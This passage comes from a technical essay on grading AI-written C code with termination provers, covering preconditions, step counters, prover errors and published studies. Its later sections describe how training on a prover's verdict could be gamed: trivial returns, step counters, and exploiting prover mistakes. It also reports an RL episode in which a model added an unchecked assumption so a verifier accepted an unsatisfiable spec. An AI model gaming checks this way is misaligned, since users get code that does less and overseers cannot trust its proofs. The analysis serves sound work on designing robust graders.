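        p = p ^ (x & 1);    // flip p if the last bit is 1
        x = x >> 1;         // drop the last bit
    }
    return p;
}
```

The number 13 is 1101 in binary. The loop takes x through 13, 6, 3, 1 and 0 and flips p three times, so the function returns 1.

As with `gcd`, the grader adds a `main` function that calls `parity` with an arbitrary argument. The task promises that x is not negative, and `main` has to express that promise:

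```c
int main() {
    int x = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
    if (x < 0) return 0;    // precondition from the task
    parity(x);
    return 0;
}
```

A precondition is a condition that the caller must meet. If x is negative, this program ends before it calls `parity`, so negative inputs can't affect the verdict.

The grader then chooses an integer model. The safest choice is the one the compiler will use, such as 32-bit `int` variables. Checking whether the proof relies on overflow can also reveal bugs. *Loop Patterns in C Programs* (Pani, Veith and Zuleger, 2015) assumes that signed integers wrap around, and notes that a proof that needs this assumption has probably uncovered a bug. The study found one such bug in Ghostscript, a PostScript and PDF processor, that had gone unnoticed for sixteen years.

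With a time limit of a few minutes, the verdict for `parity` should be "terminates". Halving a positive integer and rounding down always lowers it, so x is a ranking function. CBMC could also prove termination by unwinding the loop, because 31 shifts turn any non-negative 32-bit `int` into 0.

Other programs divide the tools. Fathi, Purandare and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Based Slicing and Input-Driven Concretization*, tested six provers on 117 small programs derived from real non-termination bugs and their fixes. One of the programs is essentially

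```c
for (unsigned i = 1; i >= 0; i--)
    for (unsigned j = 7; j >= 0; j--)
        for (unsigned k = 0; k < 256; k++) ;
```

The middle loop never ends, because an unsigned variable is always at least 0. Athena and 2LS proved this. Ultimate Automizer, AProVE and CPAchecker reached no verdict, and PROTON wrongly reported that the program terminates. PROTON may have made this mistake because the middle loop returns to an earlier state only after 2³² passes, far more than a bounded search can explore. The program takes no input and hangs every time, so a single test would have exposed the bug.

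Fathi and colleagues also gave the tools one loop at a time, with unrelated code removed. On this program, PROTON then returned "unknown", and the other five tools reached the right conclusion. Across the whole set, this preprocessing helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### Missing and excessive preconditions

If the grader leaves out the line that excludes negative numbers, the prover's verdict on `parity` can change to "does not terminate". That verdict is correct, because most compilers copy the sign bit when they shift a negative number to the right, so −8 becomes −4, −2 and −1, and then stays at −1 forever. But a grader that acted on it would reject a function that does exactly what the user asked.

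If the user wanted a function that works for every `int`, the same code would be broken. But if `main` still excludes negative numbers, the prover outputs "terminates" and the grader passes the code.

Preconditions on data structures are easier to overlook. C has no built-in way to produce an arbitrary linked list, so the wrapper has to build one, and the lists that it can build become the precondition. A wrapper that builds only lists ending in `NULL` suits a function that counts nodes. If it could also build circular lists, a correct counting function would fail. But the same wrapper is wrong for a function that should report whether a list contains a cycle:

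```c
int has_cycle(struct node *p) {
    while (p != NULL) p = p->next;
    return 0;
}
```

This function halts on every list that ends in `NULL` and returns the right answer. On a list with a cycle, it should return 1 but never halts. The wrapper leaves out lists with cycles, which are the inputs the user cares about.

These cases may be common, because AI-written code often relies on its caller to supply sensible inputs. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysed 86,726 AI-written programs that failed to compile or crashed, and found that the code often lacked basic input checks.

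A tool can help find a missing precondition. *Proving Termination Starting from the End* (2013) presents a method for inferring conditions on the starting values under which a loop terminates. For some of the paper's test loops, the inferred condition is exact, meaning that the loop runs forever from all other values. The ideal condition for `parity` would be x ≥ 0. Someone still has to decide whether the task allows negative numbers, but comparing "x ≥ 0" with a task description is much easier than finding the problem in the code.

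### Evidence on AI-written loops

No published study appears to have measured how often AI-written code runs forever. Nogueira and colleagues left out timeouts because a timeout, unlike a crash, comes with no error message that helps identify its cause.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) counts timeouts among the failures of AI-written programs on NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. Crashes made up 44.1% of the failures, wrong answers 33.2% and timeouts 22.7%. Most of the timeouts came from exponential backtracking, a search that would eventually end but has too many combinations to try in the time allowed. Infinite loops can therefore account for at most about 11% of the failures.

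The rate also depends on the model. On easier problems, two mid-sized Gemma models timed out in 60–70% of their failures, while stronger models rarely timed out on either kind of problem. Such figures go out of date quickly because, as *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) points out, a newer model may have replaced the one studied by the time the results appear.

The evidence for human-written code is better. The study of 445 non-termination bugs that Metta and colleagues discuss is *Large-Scale Analysis of Non-Termination Bugs in Real-World OSS Projects*. In it, Shi, Xie and colleagues searched the commit messages of 1,600 C and C++ projects for phrases such as "infinite loop" and confirmed bugs in 199 projects, about one in eight. The true share is probably higher, since they could find only bugs that someone had noticed and described in those words. Of the 445 bugs, 318 were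 infinite loops and 127 were infinite recursion. About 86% of the infinite loops came from errors in the loop's own logic, such as a missing update to the loop variable. The rest came from more general mistakes, such as overflow or a wrong type conversion.

Most human-written loops are simple. *Mining Semantic Loop Idioms* covers more than 25 million lines of code, in which 90% of the loops had no nesting and very simple control flow. Pani and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting only loops in which a variable moves by constant steps towards a fixed limit and every pass reaches the test against that limit. They also ran Loopus, a tool that tries to compute an upper bound on the number of iterations. The table shows their results for four collections of C code.

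| Code | Loops | Simple counted loops | Counted loops with a bound | All loops with a bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cBench (open-source programs) | 4,157 | 37% | 94% | 79% |
| GNU coreutils (command-line tools) | 1,002 | 34% | 82% | 54% |
| SPEC CPU2006 (large applications) | 15,043 | 39% | 85% | 75% |
| WCET (timing benchmarks) | 262 | 55% | 97% | 94% |

Loopus did worst on the coreutils, partly because it had no model of the system calls that many of those loops depend on. AI-written code that relies heavily on libraries could cause the same problem. Nobody seems to have published the share of simple counted loops in AI-written code. It may be similar to the share in human code, since models learn largely from human code, but that is a guess.

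If most AI-written loops are this simple, a prover will often succeed, but it will mostly confirm what was already likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of 1,000 programs are wrong and 10 of those can run forever. A perfect termination prover would catch the 10 and pass the other 290 wrong programs. A termination check will miss most errors unless infinite loops make up a large share of them.

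### Endless servers and very slow programs

Some programs should never terminate. The core of a server often looks like this:

```c
while (1) {
    struct request r = next_request();
    handle(r);
}
```

The right verdict for a server is "does not terminate", so a grader that took points off for that verdict would fail every correct server. It would give a higher score to a version that stopped after a thousand requests, which would be useless to its owner. The grader should run the prover on `handle` to check whether the server finishes its work on every request. Cook and colleagues took this approach with Windows drivers, where every dispatch routine had to return. For AI-written code, the grader first has to determine from the task which loops the user wants to run forever.

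A program can also terminate far too late. Suppose the task is to find a subset of n numbers that adds up to a given total. A function that tries every subset always halts, but 64 numbers have 2⁶⁴ subsets, and at a billion per second the search can take about 585 years. Most of the programs that timed out in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* would eventually have halted, so a perfect termination prover would have passed them.

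### Step counters

Almost any loop becomes easy to prove if the author adds a limit on the number of steps. Here is the loop of the broken `gcd` function with such a limit:

```c
int steps = 0;
while (a != b) {
    if (++steps > 1000000) break;
    if (a > b) a = a - b;
    else       b = b - a;
}
return a;
```

The function 1,000,000 − `steps` is a linear ranking function. The proof doesn't depend on `a` or `b`, so the same line works in any loop whose body finishes and doesn't otherwise change `steps`.

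The verdict changes from "does not terminate" to "terminates", but the function is no more correct. `gcd(0, 5)` used to hang and now returns 0 instead of 5. `gcd(4294967295, 1)` used to return the right answer, 1, after more than four billion iterations. It now stops after a million subtractions and returns 4,293,967,295, an error that tests with small positive numbers would not reveal.

The grader can't simply forbid limits, because they are often good practice. A program that contacts a server should stop after a few failed attempts and report the failure. The `gcd` function, however, stops without reporting a failure and returns a number that looks like an answer.

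One way to tell the two apart is to replace `break` with a failing assertion and run a safety checker. If the checker proves that the program never reaches the assertion, the limit has no effect. For `gcd`, the checker could find that the inputs 0 and 5 reach it. But the grader first has to recognise the limit, which an author can write in many ways, for example as an extra clause in the loop condition.

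### What training on the verdict would reward

No published training run or code-generation benchmark appears to use a termination prover's verdict on ordinary code as its reward or score. Claims about the effects of such training therefore rest largely on reasoning rather than experiments.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write programs like those that scored well. If the score depended only on a proof of termination, `return 0;` would get full marks on every task. If the program also had to pass tests, the model could keep the behaviour the tests check and make the rest easy to prove terminating. It could add step counters, return early on large inputs, or avoid linked lists and floating-point numbers because the prover handles them badly. Some of these changes would be welcome, since people also find simple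 counted loops easier to understand, but the reward would not distinguish a clearer program from one that does less.

It is also hard to decide how to score "unknown". If it scores as badly as "does not terminate", the model learns to avoid any code that the prover can't analyse, including good code. But if "unknown" isn't penalised, a program that may run forever can avoid a penalty by being too complicated for the prover to analyse.

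Training would also reward the prover's mistakes. PROTON would have given full marks to the program with three nested loops. Such errors are rare on public benchmarks, but a model that generates millions of programs and learns from those that score well could trigger them much more often.

The closest experiment uses languages in which the program's author also writes the proof. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models on Dafny programs and on programs for Nagini, a verifier for Python. Their reward measures how much of the required proof succeeds, in five categories. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions (what must be true when a function returns) have a weight of 1 and termination has a weight of 0.25. In a program with all five categories, termination makes up a tenth of the partial score. A complete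 proof also earns a large bonus.

Ma and colleagues weighted the categories unequally for a reason that also applies to termination. With equal weights, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case. The model could have earned points for the easy parts without proving that the program did what it was meant to do.

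Every submission also goes through a check for cheating, which rejects a program that strengthens a precondition, deletes a termination measure or tells the verifier to assume what it should prove. In one recorded episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model identified this and added an unchecked assumption, after which the verifier, working as designed, accepted the whole program. The check gave this submission a lower score than submitting nothing would have earned.

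Partial credit raised the share of unseen Dafny tasks the biggest model solved from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% when the reward was all or nothing. The model learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward when every attempt at a task fails. A termination prover's verdict has the same weakness, because a program with proofs for four of its five loops gets the same "unknown" as one with no proofs.

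A grader could score code by the share of its loops that are proved to terminate, but the model could then raise its score by adding loops that are trivial to prove. Ma and colleagues avoid this by fixing the list of things to prove before the model starts. In ordinary code, the model chooses which loops to write, so there is no such list.

An older experiment shows why ignoring termination is also risky. AI Programmer evolved programs by keeping and recombining those whose output scored best. *AI Programmer* (2017) reports that infinite loops often appeared in early generations because the score favoured good output at the expense of running time. The system used a much simpler remedy than a prover. It stopped any program that exceeded a maximum number of instructions and could then lower that program's score.

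### The case for a termination grade

For most other formal properties, somebody has to write a specification of what the program should do. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the median specification was 16 lines long for textbook-style Dafny programs and 117 lines for tasks based on real Python projects. Grading termination requires specifying only which inputs are permitted, and for many functions the types and a sentence in the task already do this. The grader can apply the same check to thousands of programs with unrelated purposes.

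Termination is a fixed property, so it is also harder to weaken than a specification written for each program. Li and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 sometimes wrote postconditions so incomplete that faulty programs satisfied them. An author can still cheat on termination by writing a precondition that excludes too many inputs, but the grader has much less to inspect in a precondition than in a full specification.

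Proofs of other properties may depend on termination. A postcondition describes the state in which a function returns, so a function that never returns can't violate it. A sorting function whose body is `while (1) ;` satisfies the postcondition "the array is sorted", and a verifier that checked only postconditions would accept it. In training, a model could satisfy every postcondition this way unless the reward also required termination.

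The strongest argument for a prover is that it covers inputs that no test includes. Random tests would probably miss the seven inputs on which the 32-bit trial-division loop hangs, but an attacker who reads the code can choose one. For a server, the probability of hitting a bad input at random is therefore a poor measure of the risk. *IA Loop Characterizations* (Awadhutkar, Santhanam and colleagues) describes how attackers use expensive loops to make a service unavailable, and an infinite loop is the extreme case.

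A confirmed "does not terminate" verdict is also useful feedback. For `parity` without a precondition, it shows that x = −1 causes an endless loop. The author can reproduce the problem, then either fix the code or explain why that input can't occur. An infinite loop with a confirmed witness is therefore a good reason to send code back, even when a "terminates" verdict deserves few points.

### Timeouts, complexity bounds and required measures

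The table compares three ways to grade the programs in this section, assuming that each analysis succeeds.

| Program | Tests with a time limit | Termination prover | Proved bound on iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken `gcd` | fails if a test has exactly one zero | "does not terminate" | none exists |
| `gcd` with a step counter | passes on small numbers | "terminates" | 1,000,000 |
| search through all subsets | fails on large inputs | "terminates" | 2ⁿ |
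| server loop | always reaches the limit | "does not terminate" | none exists |

Time limits take little compute, work in every language, and stop both slow and endless programs. When a test reaches the limit, a prover can sometimes determine whether the run would have finished. The grader replaces the arbitrary inputs in `main` with the values from the test that timed out, then runs the prover on this simpler program. A result of "does not terminate" proves that the original program has a bug, as long as the task permits those values, while "terminates" shows only that the program would finish on that test.

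Fathi and colleagues tested a program that reads two arrays by giving it fixed inputs. Athena and 2LS had reached no verdict on the original program, but they reached verdicts on several fixed-input versions, including some that run forever. Fixing the inputs can also make the analysis take longer, so it isn't a reliable shortcut.

Complexity bounds, such as the upper limits on running time that KoAT computes, are a stricter grading criterion than termination. `parity` and the subset search both terminate, but `parity` needs at most 31 iterations for a non-negative 32-bit number, while the subset search needs up to 2ⁿ. Given the maximum n, a grader would accept `parity` and reject the subset search.

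Asking for a bound may cost few additional "unknown" verdicts. In *A Simple and Scalable Static Analysis for Bound Analysis* (2014), the analysis covered 4,210 loops and found a bound for 98% of those that it proved terminating. Some of the bounds were better than the structure of the code suggests. Consider

```c
int waiting = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    waiting++;
    while (waiting > 0 && __VERIFIER_nondet_int()) waiting--;
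}
```

The inner loop runs at most n times in total, because each pass through the outer loop adds one item and each inner pass removes one. The nesting alone would suggest about n² steps. The analysis found a smaller bound than the nesting suggests for 107 of 305 loops whose counter, like `waiting`, is not reset each time the loop starts.

Bounds have their own problems as a grade. Awadhutkar and colleagues note that automatic tools find precise bounds only for relatively simple loops, and an imprecise bound can make fast code look slow. The grader also has to decide how many steps are acceptable for each task. A step counter gives even the broken `gcd` a constant bound of a million iterations, so the grader still needs tests or a specification to check the answers.

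A grader that can choose the language can require the code's author to supply a termination measure, as Dafny does for many loops. Verus for Rust and Nagini for Python also rely on the author's annotations. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code with a complete proof for 97.6% of unseen Dafny tasks without special training. Their own model, which they trained on Dafny, reached only 36.6% on a set of Verus tasks, up from 17.2% before training. These figures are for proofs of full specifications, so proving termination alone should usually be easier.

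Even a complete proof may not cover the code that the user runs. For the tasks based on real Python projects, the model wrote a separate program for Nagini that captured the required behaviour, and the proof applied only to that program. When the model also had to change the project, Ma and colleagues judged the change by the project's own tests. Training raised the share of changes that passed from 59.6% to 72.5%. The model's proof was complete in 88.1% of the attempts, so some changes failed the tests even though the accompanying proof was valid.
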